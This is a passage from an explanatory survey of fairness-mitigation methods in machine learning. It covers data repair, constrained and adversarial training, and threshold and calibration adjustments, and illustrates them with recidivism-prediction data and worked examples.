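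How much predictive power the data keep after repair depends heavily on the dataset. Feldman and colleagues averaged a model's accuracy on each of the two outcomes, a measure on which guessing scores 50%. On census income data, a full repair by sex lowered this average from about 74% to 72%. On German credit data, a full repair by age group (younger and older applicants) lowered it from about 72% to 50%, so the repaired data were useless for lending decisions. The researchers suspect the difference lies in the datasets themselves, and a developer cannot know which case applies without trying the repair.

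The method handles only features with a natural order, so the researchers had to drop the others. It also raises a legal problem, because the court has to know a defendant's group to find their rank within it, and two people with four prior arrests each will get different values if they belong to different groups. Race-norming adjusted employment test scores in the same way before Congress banned it. Feldman and colleagues note that their approach resembles selection practices that had recently come under legal scrutiny.

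Another weakness is that the remover treats each feature separately. If older people have more priors in group A and fewer in group B, age and priors could each have the same distribution in both groups, yet a model could still infer the group from the combination. Johndrow and Lum showed this on simulated data with two features. Adjusting the features one at a time narrowed the difference in predictions but left one group with many more very high values, while adjusting them jointly made the two distributions almost the same.

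### Removing race from recidivism data

Johndrow and Lum's joint method adjusts the features one at a time. On the Broward County records, they first adjusted age so that its distribution was the same for every race. They then modelled the number of prior offences given race and adjusted age, and replaced each person's count with the one at the same rank in the overall distribution. They did the same for the three juvenile counts and sex, modelling each on race and all the features already adjusted. Each adjusted feature retains roughly the part that race and the earlier features cannot predict. Since many people share the same count, the method breaks ties at random, and the researchers averaged over 50 versions of the data so that no one's score would depend on a single draw.

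A model trained on the adjusted data gave nearly identical distributions of risk scores for each race. It ranked a random person with a rearrest above a random person without one 71% of the time, compared with 72% before the adjustment, and about 70% for COMPAS. On this evidence Johndrow and Lum describe the effect on accuracy as minimal. The results by race, at a threshold of 50%, are less tidy:

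| | African-American | Caucasian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, before | 24% | 13% | 12% |
| False positive rate, after | 18% | 22% | 19% |
| Precision, before | 71% | 67% | 66% |
| Precision, after | 75% | 63% | 65% |

The gap in false positive rates shrank, but mostly because the model now wrongly flagged more Caucasian and Hispanic people. The Caucasian rate rose by nine percentage points and the African-American rate fell by six, which left the Caucasian rate higher. The gap in precision between groups widened. Judged by the recorded arrests, the adjusted model applies a stricter standard to Caucasian defendants, which *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* objects to.

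Johndrow and Lum respond that recorded arrests are the wrong measure of reoffending. They cite evidence that police arrested African-American drug users at several times the rate of others, although public health researchers estimated that the two populations used drugs at about the same rate. Nobody knows how much such differences distort the records as a whole, so they propose assuming that reoffending does not depend on race until there is good evidence that it does. If that assumption is true, the original scores overstated the risk of African-American defendants and the adjustment corrects them. Otherwise, the adjustment hides real differences in risk, harming defendants in the other groups and future victims.

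The experiment cannot show which is right, because its only outcome data are the disputed arrests. It does show that nearly all the racial signal can be removed from six features. Whether to remove it depends on a judgement about policing that must be made on other grounds. Even on Johndrow and Lum's view, the method relies on arrests being a fair measure of reoffending among people of the same race. It also raises the same legal difficulty as the remover, since adjusting the data for a new defendant requires that person's race.

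### Learned representations

The methods so far keep recognisable columns such as age and priors. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, replace them altogether. Training creates a small set of prototypes, which are artificial people with their own feature values. It then describes each real person by how close they are to each prototype, for instance 70% the first, 20% the second and 10% the third. A classifier sees only these percentages. Training chooses the prototypes to minimise a loss with three parts:

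L = Az × Lz + Ax × Lx + Ay × Ly

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Lz | Differences between the groups in average closeness to each prototype |
| Lx | Loss of information, measured by how badly the prototypes reproduce the person's original features |
| Ly | Errors in predicting the outcome |

The developers choose the three multipliers, and so decide how much accuracy to give up for parity. Fairlearn, a Python library of fairness tools, includes a version of this method with the same three terms, weighted equally by default.

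Each prototype has its own predicted outcome, and a person's score is the average of these predictions, weighted by the person's closeness to each prototype. If the groups have the same average closeness to every prototype, they also have the same average score. But the groups can still differ in the share of people who score above a threshold. If everyone in group A scores 0.4, while half of group B scores 0.2 and the other half 0.6, both averages are 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, no one in A is flagged, but half of B is.

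Zemel and colleagues envisaged an impartial body that would build the representation and give vendors nothing else. To test whether the representation leaked the protected attribute, they trained a simple model to predict the attribute from it. On all three of their datasets, the model's accuracy fell much closer to the 50% expected from guessing. They acknowledge that this result is specific to that model. A vendor with a more flexible model might recover more information about the attribute, because the loss equalises only the two groups' averages, and people may still be spread around those averages differently in each group.

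They also reused a representation built for predicting income to predict age. Accuracy dropped by less than 7%, and the gap between men and women shrank by more than 97%. This is encouraging for the idea of a shared, cleaned dataset, although it is only one extra task on one dataset. A drawback is that people can no longer interpret the inputs, so a defendant who could dispute a wrong count of prior convictions would find it difficult to dispute being rated 20% similar to the second prototype.

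### Synthetic records

Resampling duplicates records, which adds no new cases. SMOTE, a common alternative, creates artificial records that lie between real ones. Given two similar people with three and five prior arrests, it might add a person with four. Fair-SMOTE, the method in *Bias in Machine Learning Software* (2021), first removes records whose labels it flags as biased, then balances the data so that every combination of group and outcome is equally common. In the worked example, bringing all four combinations up to the size of the largest would add 800 artificial people to the 2,000 real ones.

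That would also raise the rearrest rate in both groups to 50%, above the true overall rate of 40%. A model trained on this data will tend to overstate risk, so a county would have to recalibrate the scores before showing them to a judge.

*Bias in Machine Learning Software* reports that Fair-SMOTE reduced bias as well as two leading methods did, with better recall (the true positive rate) and a better F1 score, which combines recall with precision. It concludes that earlier researchers were too pessimistic in expecting fairness to reduce performance. That conclusion is too strong, because recall rises whenever a model flags more people, and balancing the outcomes pushes a model to do that if the positive outcome was rare. For someone facing detention, the number of extra false positives matters at least as much as recall. Invented records also cannot reduce the noise from uninformative features,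 since they add no new facts.

Developers now also use language models to write the extra data. Karri and Mallireddy (2025), in *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems*, had GPT-4 rewrite sentences about people in various occupations with the gender changed. The prompt told the model to keep the meaning and the label and to avoid stereotypes, and automated checks then filtered the results. They compared this with simply swapping the pronouns and names:

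| Training data | Accuracy | Gap in accuracy between male and female sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 96.7% | 7.2 points |
| With words swapped | 95.6% | 0.7 points |
| With GPT-4 rewrites | 99.1% | 1.9 points |

The rewrites gave the best accuracy, but the crude word swap closed more of the gap. The experiment is a very weak test. It used logistic regression on word frequencies, although the method as described in the paper fine-tunes BERT, a neural language model. The task was to decide whether a sentence mentions "cash", and a plain search for that word would get every sentence right for both genders.

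## Methods that change the training objective

Whereas reweighing can leave every decision unchanged, in-processing methods act on the predictions themselves by changing what training minimises. Ordinary training picks the model settings θ that give the lowest average loss over the n training records:

L(θ) = (1/n) × Σ loss(prediction for person i, outcome of person i)

A common choice is the log loss, which is −ln of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If a model gives someone a 90% risk of rearrest, the loss is 0.11 if police rearrest that person and 2.3 if they do not. Nothing in the formula refers to groups, and a large group has more influence on the average than a small one. There are several ways to bring groups in:

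| Approach | What training minimises |
|---|---|
| Penalty | L(θ) + λ × disparity |
| Constraint | L(θ), allowing only models with disparity of at most ε |
| Adversary | L(θ) − α × (loss of a second model that predicts the person's group) |
| Worst-group training | The average loss of whichever group has the highest |

### Penalties

The previous section's one-feature tool flags everyone with a long criminal record, which is 60% of group A and 20% of group B. Its predictions are wrong for 24% of people. If the developers minimise the error rate plus λ times the gap between the shares of each group flagged, the existing rule scores 0.24 + 0.4λ. Flagging nobody scores 0.40, because it misses all 800 future arrestees but leaves no gap. The penalty therefore has no effect until λ exceeds 0.4, when the best model becomes one that flags nobody. Models with more features have intermediate options,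 so they usually change more gradually as λ rises.

An early version is the prejudice remover, which Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012) proposed in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*. Its disparity term is the mutual information between prediction and group, which measures how much a person's prediction reveals about their group:

R = Σ over people, Σ over outcomes y: P(y | person) × ln [ P(y | group) / P(y) ]

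If the model predicts the outcome at the same average rate in every group, each ratio is 1, its logarithm is zero, and so is the penalty. The researchers tested the method on the census income data:

| λ | Accuracy | Gap between men and women in the share predicted to earn more than $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.1% | 18.9 points |
| 5 | 84.2% | 14.3 points |
| 15 | 80.1% | 5.0 points |
| 30 | 76.9% | 1.0 point |

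The moderate drop in accuracy in the last row understates how much worse the predictions became. About 76% of the people in this dataset earn less than $50,000, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be almost as accurate. At λ = 30, the predictions contained over 80% less information about true income than the plain model's, and nearly twice as much information about sex for each unit of information about income. By that ratio, λ = 15 was the best setting in the table.

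The value of λ has no meaning outside the dataset, so developers have to train models at many values and compare the results. Large values also make training harder. Kamishima and colleagues found that results on artificial data became unstable when λ exceeded about 200, because the objective had many local minima, which are settings that no small change improves even though better ones exist elsewhere. Their model also has a separate set of weights for each group, so a court would need to know each defendant's group to use it.

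### Constraints and the reductions algorithm

With a constraint, developers choose the largest gap they will accept, and the algorithm works out how heavily to penalise disparity. The best-known method comes from Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. For statistical parity, the problem is

minimise error, subject to | F(a) − F | ≤ ε for every group a

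where F(a) is the share of group a that the tool flags and F is the share it flags overall. The slack, ε, is the permitted deviation. With two groups of equal size, a slack of 0.05 allows a gap of 10 points between them. For equalised odds, the same condition applies separately to people with the outcome and people without it. The method cannot enforce calibration or equal precision, because those measures average over people whom the classifier itself selects, such as everyone it flags.

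The algorithm reduces this problem to a series of ordinary training runs:

1. It gives each constraint k a price λₖ, which is zero or more, and combines everything into one formula, called the Lagrangian: error + Σ λₖ × (violation of constraint k).
2. It raises the prices of constraints that the current classifiers violate. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as the move of one player in a game.
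3. It converts the prices into costs for individual records. If the tool flags too many people in group A, flagging anyone in A now costs an extra δ, and with groups of equal size flagging anyone in B costs δ less.
4. The other player, an ordinary learning algorithm that can handle such costs, fits the classifier with the lowest total cost.
5. The steps repeat until neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing its choice. The output is a mixture of all the classifiers from step 4, and the tool picks one at random for each prediction.

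The one-feature tool shows why the result has to be a mixture. Suppose the developers also let it use the person's group. Among people in group A with long records, 30% are not rearrested, so flagging one of them has an expected loss of 0.3 + δ, and not flagging one has an expected loss of 0.7. If δ is below 0.4, the best classifier flags all 600 of these people, or 60% of group A. If δ is slightly above 0.4, it flags none. Neither rate matches the 20% that the classifier flags in group B. A mixture that uses the first classifier a third of the time and the second the rest of the time flags 20% of each group. The error rate rises from 24% to 32%, or to 30% with a slack of 0.05.

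In court, chance would then decide which of A's 600 defendants with long records the tool flags, even if their files are identical. That would be hard to justify to the people it flags. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that tries a grid of values for δ and keeps a single classifier, which loses some accuracy or fairness. The grid is practical only for a few groups, since four groups require three dimensions for statistical parity and six for equalised odds. The method can also produce a tool that does not need the protected attribute when in use. In this example, though, a tool that sees only the length of a person's record would have to flag nobody to reach parity, unless it flagged people at random.

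The main attraction of the method is its guarantee for new data. For most types of classifier, with high probability,

error ≤ error of the best fair classifier + a margin of order 1/√n

disparity for group a ≤ a margin of order 1/√n(a)

where n(a) is the number of training records from that group. A group with a quarter as many records therefore has a margin twice as wide. For equalised odds the count that matters is smaller still, such as the 300 people in group B whom police rearrested. The guarantee assumes that the new people come from the same population as the training data and that the learning algorithm really finds the cheapest classifier each time. It is also weak for a very flexible model trained on few records.

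Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, including the COMPAS records, and held back a quarter of each for testing. The method generally matched or beat reweighing, relabelling and threshold adjustment, and on most of the datasets it removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. Reweighing often left a substantial disparity. The method is now part of the Fairlearn library. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on debiasing methods, says that the underlying learning algorithm needs no information about the constraint or the protected attribute.

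### Adversarial debiasing

Predictions satisfy statistical parity if they contain no information about a person's group. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) applies this idea by training a second model, the adversary, alongside the predictor to recover the protected attribute from the predictor's output. For equalised odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome, so the prediction helps it only if the prediction contains information about the group that the outcome does not.

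At each step, the adversary's weights change to lower its own loss, L_A. The predictor's weights move in the opposite direction to

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

where L_P is the predictor's loss and ∇ gives the direction in which a loss rises fastest as the predictor's weights change. The first term makes the predictions more accurate. The second removes the part of that change that would also affect the adversary's loss, since otherwise better predictions could make the adversary's task easier. The third actively makes the adversary worse, and α sets how strongly.

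Training can be unstable because each model's changes alter the problem the other is solving. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method achieves the chosen criterion if both models converge and the adversary is strong enough, but they acknowledge that neural networks rarely meet the proof's assumptions. They report that training quickly diverges with poor settings. Their early runs often ended closer to statistical parity than to equalised odds, which was the target. Increasing α over time while reducing the predictor's step size helped.

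They then tested the method on the census income data, with a high income as the positive outcome:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Share of high earners missed | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

Overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the remaining gaps were not statistically significant. But the model correctly identified only two more high-earning women (327 instead of 325) and 222 fewer high-earning men (1,840 instead of 2,062). This is levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other, and it can't be seen from the overall accuracy and the gaps alone.

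In a small artificial test, the plain model gave weights of about 0.7 to both the protected attribute and a feature correlated with it. After adversarial training, the weights were about −0.6 on the attribute and 0.6 on the feature, so the model was using the attribute to subtract what the feature revealed about it. The model could not have made this correction without the attribute, but using the attribute raises the same kind of legal problem as race-norming.

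### Worst-group training

Levelling down is possible because penalties, constraints and adversaries all target the difference between groups. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead targets the group for which the model performs worst:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of L(θ, g)

where L(θ, g) is the average loss in group g. Making a better-off group worse does not improve this quantity, so training has no reason to do it unless it helps the worst-off group. The result may still be unequal.

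Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested group DRO on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with the task of telling blond hair from dark. They defined groups by both sex and hair colour. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men, and ordinary networks did badly on that group. The table gives accuracy on new images, first on average and then for the worst group:

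| | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 94.8% / 41.1% | 94.7% / 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.8% / 37.8% | 93.5% / 86.7% |
| Training stopped early | 94.6% / 25.0% | 91.8% / 88.3% |

With standard settings, group DRO gave no benefit. The network classified every training image correctly, so the loss was close to zero in every group and there was no worst group left to improve. When the researchers stopped the network from fitting the training data perfectly, group DRO more than doubled accuracy for the worst group and lowered average accuracy by two or three points. On a set of bird photographs, it gave some benefit even with standard settings.

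The approach is less suitable when one group's outcomes are harder to predict. That group's loss then stays the highest no matter how the model changes, and training may reduce accuracy for everyone else for little benefit.

### Fairness that does not carry over to new data

Large networks cause the same problem for other training-time methods. Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, studied MinDiff, a penalty included in Google's TensorFlow software, on the same hair-colour task. They measured the gap between men and women in the share of blond people the network missed. The strongest penalty cut the gap from 49 to 37 points in their smallest network, but only from 43 to 42 in the largest. The large network soon made no errors on the training data, so the training gap was zero and the penalty no longer had any effect, which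 the researchers call an "illusion of fairness". Penalties for statistical parity avoid this problem, because a model that reproduces every label still flags the groups at different rates when their base rates differ.

In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tried three penalties on a network that detects five conditions in chest X-rays. They measured how often it ranked an image with the condition above one without it, and compared the results for men and women. These are the average gaps:

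| Penalty | Training images (about 179,000) | Validation images (about 45,000) | Test images (234) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 points | 0.7 points | 4.7 points |
| Equal loss | 0.3 points | 0.5 points | 2.8 points |
| Equalised odds | 0.2 points | 0.7 points | 8.7 points |
| Statistical parity | 0.4 points | 1.1 points | 7.6 points |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that penalties can make a network less fair on new data than training without a penalty. Their test results are consistent with this, but the test set had only 234 images, which is very few to split by sex and condition. On the much larger validation set, the gaps were small with or without a penalty, so it is safer to conclude that the penalties did not reliably help. The equal loss penalty did best on the test images, but it also widened the gap between age groups, which it was not designed to control.

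Court data are different, because no model can fit them perfectly if people with identical records have different outcomes. Even so, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found that neural networks trained on COMPAS records were less fair on new defendants than on the training data, especially when there were few records. Some penalties doubled the discrepancy compared with ordinary training. The researchers then drew half of each training batch from each group, which reduced the racial gap in predictions for new defendants:

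| Method | 250 records | 250, balanced batches | 2,500 records | 2,500, balanced batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the difference in average predictions | 5.3 points | 4.5 points | 1.7 points | 0.5 points |
| Prejudice remover | 15.9 points | 14.4 points | 15.1 points | 14.2 points |

Laakom and colleagues say that balancing reduces the gap by an order of magnitude. That is true of some methods when there is plenty of data, but the prejudice remover barely improved.

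Other remedies limit how closely the network can fit the training data. Veldanda and colleagues had success with early stopping and "flooding", which pushes the loss back up whenever it falls below a set floor, but flooding did little on a second dataset. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) recommends applying the fairness constraint only to the network's final layer.

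None of these remedies addresses a change in the population. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) trained classifiers on data from California and tested them across eight states. When the population changed, the reductions approach produced less fair results than a standard classifier with no fairness constraint. The paper promotes a rival method, but the result is plausible because the guarantee for reductions covers only the population that the training data came from. A county that buys a risk tool developed elsewhere faces a similar problem.

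### Loose substitutes for the real measure

Most training methods improve a model through many tiny changes to its weights. A tiny change usually moves nobody across the threshold, so the share of people flagged stays exactly the same and gives training no direction to follow. Developers therefore replace the yes-or-no decision with a smooth function φ, called a surrogate, of each person's distance d from the threshold:

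surrogate gap = average of φ(d) in group A − average of φ(d) in group B

The simplest surrogate is d itself, which amounts to requiring zero covariance between group and score. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can satisfy this constraint perfectly and still violate parity. Suppose 60% of group A are 1 unit above the threshold and 40% are 1.5 units below it, while 20% of group B are 4 units above and 80% are 1 unit below. Both groups average zero, because the few people far above the threshold in group B offset the many below it. The surrogate gap is therefore zero, but the tool flags 60% of group A and 20% of group B.

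The sigmoid, an S-shaped surrogate, limits the influence of people far from the threshold. In this example the standard sigmoid gives a gap of 10 points, which is better than zero but well short of the true 40. A steeper curve would come closer, but it is nearly flat except around the threshold, so most people would provide little guidance for training. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) uses a steeper curve and imposes a hard limit on the surrogate instead of a penalty. These constraints approximate the real measure more closely, but they make the training problem nonconvex, so an algorithm may settle on a poor solution.

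In the X-ray experiment, the equal-loss penalty used loss as a substitute for accuracy, with the aim of making the network equally accurate for men and women. For pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, the gap between men and women on the training images was 0.6 points both with and without the penalty. On the validation images, it was 1.5 points with the penalty and 1.3 without. The gaps are small, but equalising the loss evidently did not equalise the accuracy that the researchers cared about.

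Some methods constrain only the weights on training records. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) does this for boosting, which combines many simple models. The paper notes that constraining the weights gives no formal guarantee about the classifier's predictions.

### Computing cost

Reductions require training a new model in every round. Agarwal and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of rounds, which quadruples each time developers halve the error they will tolerate in the solution. Adversarial debiasing trains two models together, and penalties require a separate training run for each value of λ. Veldanda and colleagues found that MinDiff was also sensitive to network size and batch size, which adds combinations to try. The extra computation hardly matters for a risk tool with nine factors and a few thousand records, because each run is quick, but it may limit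 developers of a large network to a few settings.

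## Methods that adjust a finished model's scores and decisions

Post-processing is the only option for a county that buys a finished risk tool. It takes little computation because the model does not have to be retrained, but it requires past cases with scores, outcomes and group membership. Most methods also require each new defendant's group membership.

### The error rates each group can reach

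*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* shows how to reach equalised odds with a tool that cannot be retrained. On a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, a tool that gives only yes-or-no flags has one point per group. In the worked example, group A is at (40%, 60%) and group B is at (17%, 60%). For each group, a court could follow the tool, reverse its recommendations, flag nobody (0%, 0%) or flag everybody (100%, 100%). By choosing at random among these four policies, it can reach any point in the four-sided region between them, but no point outside it.

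Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point has to lie in both regions. Group A cannot reach B's position. If the court lowers A's false positive rate to 17% by clearing flagged people at random, the true positive rate falls to 26%. Group B can reach A's position, however. Let q be the share of B's cases in which the court follows the tool, and f the share it flags regardless:

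true positive rate: 0.60q + f = 0.60

false positive rate: 0.17q + f = 0.40

Subtracting one equation from the other gives q = 0.47, and then f = 0.32. The court clears the remaining 21% regardless. For the 1,000 people in group B, this means:

| Policy, assigned by lottery | People | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the tool | 467 | 84 | 56 |
| Flag regardless | 320 | 96 | 224 |
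| Clear regardless | 213 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 | 280 |

As calculated earlier, wrong flags in group B rise from 120 to 280 and precision falls to 39%, while nothing changes for anyone in group A. Total errors across both groups rise from 640 to 800, the same number a tool would make if it flagged nobody. This is a clear case of levelling down, and the people in group B who are harmed by it are chosen at random.

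The paper's defence of the approach rests partly on incentives. Equalised odds ties the tool's performance to the group it predicts worst, so whoever runs the tool has a reason to collect better data on that group. This is plausible for a bank, which loses money on bad predictions, but less convincing for a county jail, where the defendant bears most of the harm from a wrong flag.

### Why full scores do better than flags

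If the court has the scores themselves, each possible threshold gives another point. These points form the group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which shows what share of future arrestees the tool flags at each false positive rate. The curve usually lies above the straight lines produced by randomly mixing flags.

The higher threshold for group A that the vendor tried earlier is an example. It flagged 300 people, of whom police later rearrested 210, giving a false positive rate of 18% and a true positive rate of 42%. Clearing flagged people at random would have left a true positive rate of only 27% at the same false positive rate. If group B moves to 18% and 42% as well, its wrong flags fall from 280 to 126, and total errors fall from 800 to 680. However, the tool then flags 126 of the people in group B who are later rearrested, down from 180.

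If two groups' ROC curves cross at a useful point, the court can give both groups the same true and false positive rates without a lottery. Otherwise, it needs two thresholds for at least one group. It clears everyone below the lower threshold, flags everyone above the upper one, and flags people in between with a fixed probability. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, so it needs just one threshold per group and no lottery.

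There is also a guarantee about the quality of the result. If the score is the best possible prediction from the available features, then the best equalised-odds classifier is some set of thresholds on that score. For an imperfect score,

expected loss ≤ loss of the best equalised-odds classifier + 2√2 × d

where d is the largest difference, at any threshold and in either group, between the score's true or false positive rate and that of the best possible score. The bound is loose. If d is 5 percentage points, it allows an extra loss of 14 points. In practice thresholds have done much better than this suggests, since Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that they matched or beat every rival tested. Cruz and Hardt also supply a version that accepts a chosen gap in error rates instead of insisting on zero, which avoids some of the damage in the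 example above.

People can belong to several groups at once. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) shows that, for a variety of fairness constraints, the best decision rule still uses thresholds, with one adjustable number per group. Ten overlapping groups therefore need only ten numbers, even though there are up to 1,024 possible combinations of membership.

A more basic weakness is that the adjustment uses only scores, groups and outcomes, and takes no account of why the groups differ. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* illustrates this with two imaginary scores. One combines relevant evidence, such as a person's financial record, with a stand-in for group membership, such as the language spoken at home. The other uses only wealth, which predicts repayment equally well in every group. The paper gives both cases identical data on scores, groups and outcomes,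 so any method of this kind must make the same correction in both. That correction removes profiling in the first case but treats equally wealthy people differently because of their group in the second.

### Reversing the uncertain cases

Reject-option classification uses group membership to decide cases in a critical region around the cut-off. Within that region, everyone from the disadvantaged group gets the favourable outcome and everyone from the advantaged group gets the unfavourable one, as *BiMi Sheets* describes. The name comes from systems that decline to decide uncertain cases and pass them to a person.

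*fairmodels* (2021), a software package, gives an example in which a high score is favourable. With a cut-off of 0.6 and a radius of 0.1, the critical region runs from 0.5 to 0.7. An advantaged applicant who scores 0.65 moves to 0.55 and loses the favourable decision, while a disadvantaged applicant who scores 0.55 moves to 0.65 and gains it. People outside the region keep their scores.

This amounts to setting a separate threshold for each group. In the example, advantaged applicants need a score of 0.7 and disadvantaged applicants need 0.5. The method is distinctive because it moves both thresholds by the same distance, which may not equalise any particular rate, so the user has to try several radii and measure the result.

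According to *Post-processing Algorithms*, an online guide, the method relies on the same assumption as preferential sampling, that prejudice most often affects ambiguous cases. Like relabelling, the method suits hiring decisions better than predictions of rearrest, because if police watch one neighbourhood more closely, they distort the scores of everyone who lives there, including people far from the cut-off.

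### What equal rates cost in Broward County

Separate thresholds make decisions less effective if the scores are accurate, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how much less from the records of 3,377 Black and White defendants in Broward County. They trained a new model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years, without using race as an input. They then looked for the rule that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants, with and without a fairness constraint.

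The best rule under each constraint is again a set of thresholds. To see why for equal false positive rates, suppose a court detains four people with a 10% risk of violence and releases nine people of the same race with a 60% risk. If it released the four and detained the nine, it would free an average of 3.6 people who would not have offended and detain 3.6 others who would not have either. The false positive rate would stay the same, but the court would prevent an average of 5.4 crimes instead of 0.4. It can keep making such exchanges until it detains everyone of that race above some level of risk and nobody below it.

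The table compares the best rule under each constraint with a single threshold for everyone. "Low risk" means that the single threshold would have released the person.

| Constraint | Detained people who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

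For every 1,000 people detained, equal false positive rates would mean jailing 140 low-risk people instead of 140 higher-risk people. But the single threshold would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of White defendants. Among people with no later arrest for violence, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of White defendants.

These estimates depend on holding detention at 30%. A county could instead equalise the rates by releasing more Black defendants and detaining no additional White ones. That would probably lead to more crime than the table shows, but fewer people would be in jail, and the table does not show whether that trade-off is better. The estimates also rely on recorded arrests being a correct measure of violence and leave out long-term effects, such as a detained person losing a job and later offending. The difference between 7% and 9% comes from one county, so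 I would not read much into it.

Equal base rates would not remove the conflict either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulate two populations with the same average risk, one of which has more high-risk people. With a single threshold, more of that group is detained and its false positive rate is higher.

### Keeping the scores calibrated

After the lottery in the worked example, a flag no longer means the same thing in both groups. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) looked for a method that equalises errors while keeping scores calibrated within each group. They extended the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues and proved that, apart from that theorem's two exceptions, calibrated scores can equalise at most one error measure.

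Their method, calibrated equalised odds, measures errors with average scores instead of flags. The generalised false positive rate is the average score of people without the outcome. The method leaves the group with the higher error alone and makes the other group's scores less informative:

new score = the group's base rate, with probability α; the original score otherwise

α = (error in A − error in B) / (error in B if everyone gets the base rate − error in B)

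Suppose the scores in the worked example are calibrated, and people who are not rearrested have an average score of 40% in group A and 17% in group B. Giving everyone in group B the base rate of 30% would raise the group B average to 30%, the highest that calibrated scores can produce. That is still below 40%, so the method cannot make the two averages equal.

It can work if the tool predicts better for group A. Suppose the people in A who will be rearrested have an average score of 75%, and the rest of A averages 25%. Then α is 0.61, and the court sees an uninformative 30% for 611 of the 1,000 people in group B. The two groups now have the same average score for people who won't be rearrested. But the average for people in B who will be rearrested falls from 60% to 42%, which widens the gap with group A from 15 points to 33.

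Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that the method achieves equality only by making predictions worse for one group, and that it picks the people affected at random. No other method could meet both conditions with fewer errors, so they treat the result as a warning about trying to meet both. In their tests, the method made predictions only slightly worse on heart disease data, where the groups' weighted errors were already similar. On income data, equalising one type of error between men and women widened the gap in the other. On COMPAS data, matching the false positive rates was impossible for the same reason as in the example. They conclude that better data or features for African-American defendants would help most there.

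### Multicalibration

As the example of the bank that scores by postcode showed, calibration within large groups does not protect creditworthy people whom a model lumps together with others. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, therefore require calibration in a large collection of overlapping subgroups, such as every group that four features can define. Scores are multicalibrated if, apart from a small fraction of each subgroup,

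| average score − average true risk | ≤ α, for every subgroup S and every score v, among people in S who score v

Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Give everyone a score of 0.5, or start from an existing model's scores.
2. Divide the scores into narrow bands, and take each combination of subgroup and band that contains enough people.
3. Compare the average score in that combination with the observed outcome rate.
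4. If the two differ by too much, shift all the scores in the combination by the difference, keeping them between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat until every combination passes, then give everyone in the same band the band's average score.

Suppose the 300 flagged people in group B all have a score of 60%, which matches their rearrest rate. If 100 of them are under 25 and have a rearrest rate of 80%, the other 200 must have a rate of 50%. The algorithm would raise the younger people's scores to 80% and lower the others' to 50%. Each correction reduces the squared error between the scores and the true risks by at least a fixed amount, so the process has to end.

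This is also why multicalibration reduces accuracy only slightly. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that some multicalibrated predictor has a squared error within 6α of the best model in any comparison set. But each correction changes which people the algorithm checks next, so it can start fitting quirks of the sample. Their version limits this by revealing an outcome rate, with some noise added, only when the current score is far enough off.

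Multicalibration does not equalise error rates, and its inventors, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, do not want it to. They imagine a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain every day in one city and 20% in another, and it rains on eight days out of ten in the first and two in the second. The forecasts were right, even though the first city's sunny days received higher forecasts of rain than the second's, because nobody could have told in advance which days would be sunny. The inventors also say that the method does not address unfair data. If arrest records overstate the risk in a subgroup, the algorithm will closely reproduce that error.

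It is unclear whether a separate multicalibration step is worthwhile on small datasets, since it needs records that could otherwise help train the model. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, cite benchmark results by Hansen and colleagues in which ordinary calibration methods sometimes produced better multicalibration than a dedicated step. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) cites the same work as finding that the step has limited effect on tabular data, which is the kind courts have.

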